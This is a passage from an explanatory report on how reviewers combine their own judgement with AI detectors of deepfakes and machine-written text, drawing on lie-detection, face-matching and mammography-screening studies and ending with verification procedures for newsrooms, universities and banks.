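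Earlier studies of lie detection had similar results. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere (2021) in which software alone classified 69% of statements correctly. When people could adjust or overrule its verdicts, accuracy fell to chance level. In another experiment, by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues (2024), people were less willing to accuse anyone of lying without an algorithm's support. Those who chose to see its predictions were more likely to follow an accusation than those who were shown one without asking.

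The difference between asking for a verdict and receiving one unasked matters in universities. A lecturer might paste a suspicious essay into a detector, like the volunteers who asked for a verdict, or find a score beside every submission, like those who didn't ask. The comparison is only partial because the volunteers judged strangers' anecdotes and faced no consequences, whereas a lecturer knows the student and may already have a reason for suspicion.

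### Whose advice people take

To measure how much weight people give to advice, researchers need to know what those people thought before they received it. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, gave 87 students in Osaka 30 Japanese news articles and asked them to estimate how much of each a person had written. Ten articles came entirely from people, ten came entirely from GPT-2, an early text generator, and ten began with human text and ended with machine text. Each student gave an estimate from 0 to 100, saw another estimate and then gave a final answer. The other estimate came from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, for some students and from another student in the experiment for the rest. Students earned more for accurate answers.

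The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved divided by how far they would have had to move to adopt the advice completely:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A student who first estimates 40, sees advice of 80 and changes the estimate to 60 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.59 and other students' advice a weight of 0.33. This gap had little to do with quality, since ChatGPT's advice scored 0.721 and the students' advice 0.719 on a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate and answering 50 every time would score 0.60.

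The students probably gave ChatGPT's advice about the right weight and their peers' advice too little. When two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, it is best to average them, giving each a weight of 0.5. The students' first answers were roughly as accurate as the advice from either source, so they lost information by largely ignoring their peers. Accuracy rose from 0.703 to 0.734 among students who saw ChatGPT's advice, and from 0.713 to 0.727 among those who saw a peer's.

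In further sessions in 2025, Fu and Hanaki added advice from university linguists. Students gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's that year. The linguists' estimates were somewhat less accurate, at 0.69, although the researchers had paid only the students for accuracy. The students could not see how accurate any source was, so they had to judge it by its label. Their answers improved only when the advice was good.

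ChatGPT is a general chatbot, not a dedicated detector, and GPT-2's writing is crude compared with that of current models. The researchers also asked ChatGPT how "real" each article was, not how much of it a person had written. The study is therefore better evidence of how people treat a source they believe to be competent than of how well ChatGPT detects AI text. Staff who have never seen a detector's error rates might treat it similarly if it has a familiar name.

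### Journalists working to a deadline

People in these experiments had little to go on except the item and the advice, whereas journalists can phone a source, look for the original upload or ask an editor for more time. In *Dungeons & Deepfakes*, Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how journalists combine those checks with a detector. They used a format borrowed from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which a game master describes a situation and the players decide what to do.

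The first journalist to try the game described it in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. Over Zoom, Sohrawardi took the reporter through a scenario about a story that would be "a bombshell" if it were true. The full study put 24 US journalists into similar breaking-news scenarios, in which they could use DeFake, a detector that the researchers had built for journalists.

According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*, participants usually began with traditional checks, such as contacting sources they already knew. They might then use the detector if they hit an obstacle or ran short of time. They checked videos more thoroughly when the story could have a large social or political effect. A few relied too heavily on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression.

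If a detector is reliable, its agreement with a journalist's first impression is evidence. But the journalist may accept a result that fits that impression and look for faults only in one that does not. For example, a reporter who thinks a video is genuine may stop checking when the detector agrees, and never make the phone call that might have exposed it as fake. If the detector had flagged the video, the same reporter would probably have made the call. This is confirmation bias, the habit of testing evidence harder when it contradicts an existing belief, and it can occur alongside automation bias in the same decision.

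The team later repeated the role-play with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, time pressure, the likely impact of the story and any explicit suspicion that the video was fake influenced how journalists used the tool. Journalists showed both automation bias and confirmation bias. The method captures the order in which journalists do things, which a slider experiment cannot, but a study of 24 people in invented situations can't show how often these mistakes happen in newsrooms. The researchers had built the tool they were testing, but they still advised against releasing such software until journalists better understood its limits, including its weakness on poorly lit or heavily compressed video.

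How much a journalist should trust a detector's result also depends on why they used it. Many will use one when no source can vouch for a clip and the deadline is close. These clips are likely to include a larger share of fakes than those a newsroom can clear with one call, so a flag on one is more likely to be correct. But in these cases the journalist also has the least other evidence for catching the detector's mistakes.

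### Many false alarms and very few fakes

People learn from experience with a tool, and false alarms can teach them to ignore it. Security teams who watch company networks for intrusions know this problem well, and a 2022 study by Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic of how these analysts see their alarms is titled *99% false positives*. Research on automated alarms separates how people respond to an alarm from how they respond to silence. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Eric Chancey and colleagues, in which the false alarm rate affected responses to alarms but not to silence, while the rate of missed events affected responses to silence but not to alarms. The 30% detector, by contrast, also changed how participants treated its "real" verdicts, at least among those who had not read about the harms.

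In the last row of the previous section's table, 90 flags were right and 396 were wrong, so ignoring flags is tempting. A reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 81% of the time but catch nobody. One who looked into a random fifth of them would find about 18 of the 90 AI-written essays that the detector had flagged. Under the costs assumed earlier, all 486 flags were worth a two-hour inquiry, though a reviewer who has just cleared ten honest students in a row may find that hard to believe.

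When an organisation chooses a threshold, it should therefore consider how its reviewers will respond. A lower threshold flags more fakes, but the extra false alarms may lead staff to dismiss more of the correct flags. For example, if a change raises the detector's sensitivity from 80% to 90%, but staff go from investigating every flag to investigating two in three, the share of fakes investigated falls from 80% to 60%. These figures are hypothetical, and the real effect will depend on the staff and their workload.

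Rarity causes a different problem when people do the searching themselves. Airport screeners look at X-rays of thousands of bags that contain no weapon. In laboratory searches modelled on this work, people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they appear in half of the images. This is partly because people who rarely find anything need stronger evidence before they report a target, and tend to end each search sooner. Airports try to counter this by adding images of fictional weapons to the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see more targets and find out when they have missed one.

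This applies most directly to staff who inspect files that a detector has cleared. A moderator who looks through unflagged videos for missed fakes is searching for something rare and will probably miss some for the same reason. It is less clear how much rarity affects someone who reviews only flagged files, because fakes are more common among those. The experiments on faces and lies can't settle this question because half of their items were fake or deceptive.

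When fakes are rare, it is also hard for staff to learn from experience that a detector misses them. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 items, 100 of them fake, and flags half of the fakes and 1% of the genuine items. It clears 9,851 items, of which 9,801 are genuine, so staff who accept every all-clear will be right 99.5% of the time, even though the detector has missed 50 fakes. About two-thirds of its 149 flags will be wrong. Over a few months, staff could reasonably conclude that its all-clears are excellent and its flags are poor, though both impressions would be mostly due to how rare fakes are.

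### When a person and a tool beat either alone

Studies that report an "improvement" from pairing a person with a detector may mean that the pair did better than the person alone, the detector alone or both. A meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) compared human-AI combinations with whichever of the two did better alone, which is the hardest comparison. According to Loconte and colleagues' summary, combinations tended to help on tasks where people were already better than the AI, and to reduce performance where the AI was better.

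Some arithmetic explains the pattern. Suppose a tool gives the right verdict on 90 items out of 100, and a reviewer can override it. Each wrong verdict the reviewer overrides is a gain and each right one is a loss. Since there are nine right verdicts for every wrong one, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one. In general, the pair beats the tool alone when:

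chance of overriding a wrong verdict ÷ chance of overriding a right verdict > tool's accuracy ÷ (1 − tool's accuracy)

Suppose the reviewer is right 60% of the time, whether or not the tool is, and overrides it whenever they disagree. They override 60% of the wrong verdicts and 40% of the right ones. The ratio of those rates is 1.5, far short of the nine needed to improve on the tool. The pair gets 60 of 100 items right, the same number as the reviewer would alone. A reviewer who works this way improves on the tool only if they are more accurate than it is, as this one would be with a tool that is right 55% of the time.

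People are often weaker judges of deepfakes than that reviewer. Fu and Hanaki cite Alexander Diel and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 56 studies, which put average human accuracy at 55.5% and found that people did better with AI assistance. This is compatible with Vaccaro's result, because a person can improve with a good tool and still do worse than the tool alone. The lie-detection experiment, published after Vaccaro's meta-analysis, fits the same pattern, though it was not designed to test for it.

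In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, Matthew Groh and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge videos. According to Fu and Hanaki, the pooled judgements of many viewers were about as accurate as the best detectors, and individuals who saw a model's prediction did better than both unaided viewers and the model alone. Seeing the prediction probably helped because people and models make different mistakes. Somoray and colleagues (2025), whom Fu and Hanaki also cite, found that people and models use different cues to judge authenticity. But Groh's result comes from an older generation of fakes and detectors.

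A reviewer who is less accurate than the tool can still improve on its results by overriding it rarely and for good reasons. If the reviewer in the example overrode five of the ten wrong verdicts and only two of the 90 right ones, the pair would get 93 items right instead of 90. A reviewer has a better chance of doing this with evidence the detector never had, such as the original upload, a witness who was in the room or a student's drafts. Looking harder at the same picture is unlikely to be enough.

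Shykula and colleagues' video test, described in the first section, shows why that evidence is needed. Whether the students or the detectors did better depended on which generator made the clip. Someone who has only a clip and a score doesn't know which generator made it, so they can't tell whether to trust the software or their own eyes.

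## Who looks first, the tool or the person

An organisation can choose when its reviewer sees the detector's verdict on a clip, though it can't know in advance whether the reviewer or the detector will be right. The table lists six arrangements, some of which can be combined.

| Order | Steps | Mistakes it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with the item | The reviewer opens the file, sees the verdict beside it and decides | Items the reviewer would have misjudged alone | Little time, but a wrong verdict can sway the reviewer from the start |
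| Person first, tool after | The reviewer records a judgement, sees the verdict and may change the judgement | Over-reliance | Two decisions on every item, and people may cling to their first answer |
| Advice on request | The reviewer looks, then asks for the verdict or decides without it | Over-reliance on items where nobody asks | Confident mistakes go uncorrected |
| Advice on disagreement | The reviewer records a judgement, and the verdict appears only if it differs | Mistakes that the tool does not share | A recorded judgement on every item, and no alert when both are wrong |
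| Tool sorts the queue | The tool scores everything, and the score sets how soon, how closely or whether anyone looks | Mistakes due to haste or tiredness | The tool's misses get the least attention |
| Second look after "nothing found" | The reviewer clears an item, and an alert appears if the tool scored it high | Missed fakes | Extra reviews, and no help against wrong suspicions |

The last arrangement can take much less work than alerts on every disagreement. Suppose a moderation team receives 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake. Its reviewers spot 60% of the fakes and wrongly suspect 10% of the genuine videos. The detector flags half of the fakes and 1% of the genuine videos, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. The reviewers suspect 1,050 videos and clear 8,950. The detector flags 109 of the cleared videos, 20 of them fake. Reviewing those 109 again gives the team a chance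 to catch half of the 40 fakes it missed.

Alerting the team whenever the detector disagreed with a suspicion would add another 1,010 alerts. Of these, 980 would correctly point to a genuine video, and 30 would encourage a reviewer to drop a correct suspicion. The extra alerts might suit a university that fears false accusations better than a team that mainly fears missing fakes.

Once reviewers know that a tool alerts them whenever its result differs from theirs, they can take no alert to mean that the results match. They may then feel surer of a wrong answer than if they had worked alone.

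### The same advice at different moments

The most detailed comparison of these orders comes from face matching, which border officers do when they compare a traveller with a passport photograph. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments in which people living in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. Free software supplied verdicts that were right for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that the software could be wrong but not how often.

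In one experiment, 80 people saw the software's verdict beside half of the pairs and could press a key to see it for the other half. They asked for it on 26.5% of those pairs, probably when they were unsure, and followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. People who hadn't asked did better than people who had seen the verdict when the software was wrong, but worse when it was right, because they kept mistakes that the verdict might have corrected. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two arrangements.

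In another experiment, 86 participants judged some pairs alone and some with the tool's verdict in view. For the rest, they got advice on disagreement, meaning they answered first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. The table shows mistakes per 1,000 pairs, converted from the published percentages.

| Mistake | Verdict always in view | Verdict only on disagreement |
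|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the software, so saw no verdict | Does not apply | 19 |
| All mistakes | 77 | 68 |

The software alone would have made 75 mistakes. People did better with either kind of advice than with none, but the difference between the two kinds was not significant. People and software together did only very slightly better than the software alone.

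Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying or withholding advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The experiment with advice on request fits that conclusion, but the one with advice on disagreement fits it less well when all pairs are counted. Participants in the latter rejected 41% of the correct verdicts they saw, but they saw those verdicts only after making a mistake. Over all pairs, they rejected fewer correct verdicts than people who always saw the verdict. Their extra mistakes came from pairs that they and the software both got wrong, where no alert appeared.

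A tool's overall accuracy can overstate how reliable it is when a reviewer disagrees with it. The software was right on 92.5% of all pairs but on only 64% of those where a participant had given the opposite answer, because most of its correct verdicts were on pairs that people also found easy. Participants seem to have sensed that these alerts were less reliable, since they kept their answer after 84% of the wrong alerts and 41% of the right ones. They were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice.

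The study has limits. Each block of 40 pairs included only three wrong verdicts, so the results for wrong advice are uncertain. The participants were not officers, nothing serious depended on their answers, and half of the pairs were mismatches, whereas impostors at a border are rare.

There is less evidence on deepfakes, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), a large group of online volunteers looked for deepfakes and saw an AI's advice either with each item or after making a first judgement. The advice improved their detection, but its timing did not affect their performance. The study's model of their answers suggests that their willingness to agree with the tool depended on how much they trusted it, and that this trust changed with their expectations of its ability. Zhou and colleagues found no link between trust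 and following advice, but they measured trust with a questionnaire rather than inferring it from behaviour.

Two studies using different tasks found no significant effect of timing, so a large effect is unlikely, at least for volunteers who judge one item after another with no other information. Asking people to judge first doesn't stop the tool from influencing them. Students in Fu and Hanaki's study gave their own estimate before they saw ChatGPT's, and still moved more than halfway towards it. Groh and colleagues found that wrong predictions from a video detector sometimes made people less accurate.

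Recording the reviewer's own judgement first is still useful, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviewer agreed with the tool or simply followed it. Telling reviewers to ignore a visible score won't produce an independent judgement. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann in which people took a tool's verdicts into account even when told to disregard them.

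An organisation can also have the person and the tool judge separately, then combine their judgements. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues that combined one professional face examiner's similarity ratings with an algorithm's and reached perfect accuracy on its test. This approach needs a skilled person, a good algorithm and a formula that someone has checked on cases with known answers. Newsrooms seldom have such a formula.

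### A safety net after the first reading

Breast screening is the fullest example of a working arrangement. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, at least three radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) covered 461,818 women screened in this programme between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could read each scan in their usual software or in a viewer with AI support from the company Vara.

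The viewer combines two of the orders in the table. Before a radiologist opens a scan, the software scores it and, if it is among the least suspicious, tags it "normal" in the worklist. The radiologist still reads every scan. If the radiologist finds nothing on a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, the viewer shows an alert marking the suspicious area, which the radiologist can accept or reject. Eisemann and colleagues call this alert the safety net. The developers set a separate threshold for each function, aiming to tag about 60% of scans as normal and trigger the safety net on about 1.5%. The viewer shows no verdict on the remaining scans, whose scores are less conclusive.

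The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the viewer. The software rated 3,959 of their scans high enough for an alert. The radiologist had already found something on 1,726 of those, so the alert appeared only on the other 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one in 11 of the alerts that appeared led to a diagnosis. Of the recalls that followed an accepted alert, 38% led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

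The researchers say radiologists would otherwise have missed those 204 cancers, although the other radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct. Some of the women whose alerts were rejected may be diagnosed in the following years, and the researchers plan to check after two to three years.

Unlike the alert, the "normal" tag appears before radiologists look at the scan. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce unnecessary recalls by exploiting automation bias, but the same bias could lead radiologists to miss cancers on tagged scans. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. Radiologists in the control group, who didn't see the tags, found 25 among 107,164 scans that the software would have tagged, or 2.3 per 10,000. Automation bias would produce this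 difference, but the counts are small. The AI group also recalled women with tagged scans slightly more often than the control group recalled women whose scans would have been tagged, so its radiologists don't seem to have accepted the tags without checking the scans.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They recalled 37.4 and 38.3 women per 1,000 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The adjustment is important because PRAIM was observational and radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the viewer. Some read the "normal" scans in it and then went back to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better zoom and made consensus meetings easier. This put more of the suspicious scans in the control group.

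Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 6.0. The AI group also had a higher recall rate, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. The researchers had to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to the teams of radiologists who used both kinds of software, and compared scans that the AI had rated alike. When they tested the method on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, it found almost no effect. That is reassuring, but random assignment would have avoided the problem. Vara paid for the study, took part in its design and writing, and employed three of its authors.

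Some of the extra diagnoses may not have helped the women. About 60% of the additional cancers, which numbered one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that sometimes never becomes dangerous. Follow-up should show whether finding more of these prevents later invasive cancers.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on untagged scans and 99 seconds on scans with an alert. The scans tagged normal are probably easier to read even without the tag, and the study didn't time the control group, so it can't show how much time the tool saved.

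### One reader, two readers or none

In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every scan, but MASAI, a Swedish trial, used an AI score to decide how many radiologists would read each one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, radiologists also used the software to help detect suspicious findings, so the trial can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of that help.

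*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports that radiologists in the MASAI trial found 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the other group and had 44% less reading to do. The trial also measured interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. These rates showed that AI-supported screening was noninferior, meaning no worse by more than a margin set in advance, but not that it was better.

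The way a tool sorts the queue also determines which of its mistakes people are likely to catch. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. But each gave it to only about 45% of the interval cancers, which were found between screenings and were the hardest to see. Under MASAI's rule, most of these would have gone to a single reader.

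In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, AI software cleared low-risk mammograms by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) reports that the researchers applied this strategy and standard double reading to 31,301 women. With the AI strategy, radiologists had 63.6% less reading to do and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard double reading.

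They also recalled 14.8% more women. According to the trial's abstract, on the website of France's Institut national du cancer (2026), the recall rate did not meet the criterion for noninferiority. For every 1,000 women, the strategy led to about seven extra recalls and one extra cancer detected, roughly the same ratio of recalls to cancers as under standard reading. The increase came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, the recall and detection rates stayed stable.

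| | PRAIM | MASAI | Córdoba trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the groups formed | Radiologists chose when to use the tool | Random assignment | Both methods on every woman |
| What the score changed | A tag before reading and an alert after it | One reader or two | No reader or two |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 | 7.3 and 6.3 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 37.4 and 38.3 | 22 and 20 (interim result) | 55 and 48 |
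| Change in reading workload | Not measured | 44% lower | 64% lower |

The interim recall figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), which also gives a false positive rate of 1.5% in both of MASAI's groups. Recall rates differ between countries for many reasons, so each trial's two figures are worth comparing with each other but not with another trial's.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the scans that the software tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. When the Córdoba trial tested a similar approach with different software, recalls rose by about 15%. Eisemann and colleagues had removed the recalls that came from tagged scans and assumed that radiologists would read the others as before. In practice, radiologists may read differently when they know that software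 has removed the easy scans. The laboratory searches described earlier suggest that they would report more once targets are less rare, and the AI support may also have led them to report more. The trial can't show which mattered more, but its result is a good reason to test an arrangement with real staff before relying on a simulation.

### Whether explanations and heat maps help

An organisation also has to decide how much detail to show beside a verdict. Kokje and colleagues tested similarity scores in their remaining experiment. All 77 participants saw a match or mismatch verdict for every pair of faces. For half of the pairs they also saw a percentage showing how alike the faces were, and for the other half they could ask for it. When they had the choice, they asked for it on 12% of pairs where the verdict was right and 20% of pairs where it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to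 doubt the software. But the score didn't improve their overall performance.

When the verdict was right, participants who asked for the score did worse than those who didn't, and the researchers call the scores detrimental. That may be too strong, because people probably asked about pairs they found difficult or verdicts they already doubted, and would have made more mistakes on those pairs anyway. The finding that the scores gave no benefit over a plain verdict is better supported, and most earlier face-matching studies found the same.

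Few studies have tested heat maps on this kind of task. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment by Aidan Boyd and colleagues (2022), in which people tried to identify AI-generated faces. A plain verdict from the software improved their performance, but a heat map of the image regions that influenced the verdict did not. In other tasks, some studies found that explanations improved decisions, some found no change, and others found that people accepted more wrong advice, apparently because the mere presence of an explanation made them trust the tool.

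Marked regions are common in breast screening. PRAIM's alerts included them, as did the cases sent for further review in a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026). In the British study, the first readers never saw the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the AI had flagged the scan, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the AI's regions marked. Neither study tested alerts without marks, so the good results don't show that the marks helped. They might plausibly help because a radiologist knows what a tumour looks like and can check whether the marked area contains one. A journalist looking at a red patch on a face may not know what a sign of forgery would look like there, and so can verify little from the map.

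On this evidence, an organisation shouldn't expect a heat map to stop staff from accepting wrong verdicts. If it uses one, the map should prompt staff to make a check they can carry out themselves, such as comparing the highlighted part of a photograph with another picture of the same scene.

### What carries over to media and text

Separate thresholds for alerts and all-clears would suit media detection well, because many detectors are good at only one of them. In the image test described earlier, Hive missed most of the fakes but flagged no real images. It might therefore work well as an alert after a reviewer has found nothing, though the test included too few real images to be sure. It would be a poor way to decide which images nobody needs to check.

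A team can also set the alert threshold by how many reviews it has time for. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of ways to use AI in screening, describes a simulation with a threshold set to send as many scans to consensus as ordinary double reading did. A verification desk could set its threshold by the number of clips it has time to recheck. The number of alerts will change with the material, so the desk would have to keep adjusting the threshold.

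The value of a second check depends on how good the first one was. Suppose AI wrote one essay in ten, and a lecturer recognises 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, as in one of the studies mentioned in the first section. About 7% of the essays that raise no suspicion are still AI-written. If a tool then flags 90% of the AI-written essays and 1% of the human ones, 87% of its alerts on those essays would be right, compared with 91% if the lecturer hadn't read the essays first. An alert is therefore about as good a reason for an inquiry as it would have been without the lecturer's reading, and no better a reason for a penalty. This assumes that the lecturer and the tool make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful when both react to bland prose.

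People may contribute more on video than on still images. In a study from the University of Florida (2026), people were right about two-thirds of the time on deepfake videos, while detection programs performed at chance level. On still images, the programs did better and people were at chance. Shykula and colleagues' volunteers were also right about 64% of the time on video, if real and fake clips count equally, though the best detector in their test was better than chance. So a person's independent first look is probably more useful for a video than for a photograph, but it may be less accurate at work than in an experiment. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, found that people detected fewer deepfakes when fakes were rare, when clips were short or of low quality, and when viewers had something else to attend to.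 A moderator with a long queue may face all four conditions at once.

MASAI's way of saving time doesn't transfer easily, because it depends on having two readers to begin with. Most newsrooms and lecturers have one person to look at an item, so the same rule would leave some items with no reader. They could instead use a high score to bring in a second person, but that adds work.

Leaving low-scoring items unread is the screening practice that transfers least well to AI detection. Screening programmes can discover many of their misses, because a missed tumour usually grows and a later scan or a doctor finds it. That is how MASAI could count interval cancers. A university will probably never learn that an unflagged essay was AI-written, and a newsroom may learn that a clip was fake only if someone else investigates. Without that feedback, an organisation can't tell whether it is safe to leave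 half of its queue unread.

The other difference is that forgers, unlike tumours, can change their methods when a tool starts to catch them. New generators also appear whether or not anyone is trying to evade detection. Thresholds can need adjusting even without an adversary. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites, they had to recalibrate the threshold because the live scans differed so much from the earlier test data. An all-clear threshold for deepfakes is likely to go out of date sooner, and the organisation may not notice.

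Having the software check after the employee suits banks better than most organisations, because the check matters most when an employee is about to release money. The software can run silently during a call and alert the employee only if they approve the transfer despite a high score. The employee then has to ring the customer or colleague back on a known number, which delays an honest caller by a few minutes but gives the bank evidence it couldn't get from the voice or the detector.

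## Procedures that turn a flag into a decision

Journalists, lecturers and forensic examiners, like the bank employee who rings a caller back, need evidence that a detector can't supply. They find it in different places but follow much the same steps.

| Step | What staff do | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Log the item, who sent it and when, and ask for the best copy | Staff test a degraded copy and can't trace the original later |
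| Flag | Note what raised the suspicion, including the tool, its version and the score | Nobody can repeat the check after an update |
| Independent evidence | Look for facts that don't come from the item's pixels, sound or wording | A second look repeats the first mistake |
| Escalation | Pass an unresolved case to someone with more skill | The hardest cases stay with whoever is on duty |
| Decision | A named person decides, and may decide that the case is unresolved | The score settles the case by default |
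| Record | Write down the evidence and the reasons | The organisation can't learn how often it is wrong |
| Appeal | Let the person affected take new evidence to someone who did not decide the case | A wrong decision stands |

Many cases end early. For example, a lecturer can stop at the third step if the student gives a convincing account of the essay. But a procedure that begins only with a flag does not cover the fakes that the detector misses. Where missing one fake could be very expensive, staff should gather the independent evidence for every item of that kind, such as every transfer above a set amount, whatever the detector reports.

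### Why the second piece of evidence must come from elsewhere

A text detector judges an essay by its wording. If a lecturer rereads a flagged essay and finds the prose bland, that adds little evidence that AI wrote it, because the blandness may have triggered the flag. In the worked example where AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, the detector flagged 90 AI-written essays and 99 genuine ones. Suppose lecturers find 60% of the flagged AI-written essays bland, but also 50% of the flagged genuine ones. The likelihood ratio is 60 to 50, or 1.2. The chance that a bland, flagged essay is AI-written is then 52%, only slightly above the 48% before rereading.

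Suppose the lecturer looks up the references and finds that one of the books doesn't exist. If that happens ten times as often in flagged essays that AI wrote as in flagged essays that students wrote, the chance that AI wrote this one rises to 90%. The reference check is stronger evidence because whether a book exists doesn't depend on how predictable the prose is. A quick test of new evidence is to ask whether it would look any different if the detector were wrong. A student's essay that the detector wrongly flagged would still read as bland, but the books it cites would exist.

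Evidence can also fail this test because the same person supplied all of it. Wells Fargo, in *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)*, warns companies never to verify a request with a phone number or email address that came in the message, because a fraudster who wrote the message would also answer the phone. A journalist has the same problem when asking the account that posted a clip whether the clip is real.

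### A suspicious clip in a newsroom

The quickest check is whether somebody has already debunked the clip. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser plugin with more than 140,000 users, built by the news agency AFP, the University of Sheffield and others. The journalist enters a web address or uploads a file, and the plugin compares the text and images with a database of fakes that fact-checkers have debunked. It also suggests tools suited to the file, including detectors, metadata readers and software for working out where a picture was taken.

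If the database has no match, the journalist looks for the original file. Partnership on AI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* describes a May 2020 workshop where about 40 journalists, fact-checkers, human rights workers and technologists discussed detection tools. They agreed that a verified copy of the unmodified original was one clearly useful kind of explanation. A journalist who has both versions can compare them to see what changed, without having to interpret a score.

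A journalist often receives a clip that is several copies removed from the original. In June 2025, analysts received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran that someone had made by filming a monitor playing security-camera footage. Each copy loses metadata, the stored details of when and how a device made the file. The journalist needs to ask each person who passed the clip on where they got it, until someone can supply the file as the camera saved it. That person can also say where they were standing and what they filmed before and after.

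The next check is the place and time. Buildings, signs, weather and shadows in the clip should match the claimed location and hour. This catches real footage with a false caption, a common deception that no AI detector can catch. In early 2024, the WITNESS staff who ran the robocall test wrote in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year* that, apart from audio, most of the footage they saw online was real material with a false date, time or place, or images edited with ordinary software. AI video has become much more common since then, but a detector would still correctly pass genuine footage of an old explosion captioned as part of this week's war.

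Several people usually share the decision. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents for *Show Me the Work*. One Polish fact-checker said that everyone on his team had to agree before they published an article, because people with different views are less likely to share a bias. Some interviewees dropped a story when they could not find enough evidence to settle the claim. Others published an "unverifiable" verdict, because readers might want to know that a much-repeated claim lacks good evidence.

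### Expert help from the Rapid Response Force

Few newsrooms employ a media forensics specialist. In March 2023 WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers to outside experts. GIJN reported that about 40 experts from research and industry analysed dozens of clips in the Force's pilot. The Force has since taken cases from countries including India, Mexico, Ghana, Sudan, Ukraine, Venezuela and Georgia.

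The Georgian case concerned a video presented as evidence in a legal proceeding against protesters. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, report that the analysis flagged the video as AI. The experts then found that the flag came from blurred sections and a red circle drawn around a key area, which were ordinary edits that pointed viewers to what mattered in the case.

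The detector had picked up real alterations, but its result didn't show why someone had made them. If the review had stopped there, people might have dismissed the video as a deepfake because of an added circle. A journalist with no forensic training could have got partway to the same answer by asking for the version without the blur and the circle.

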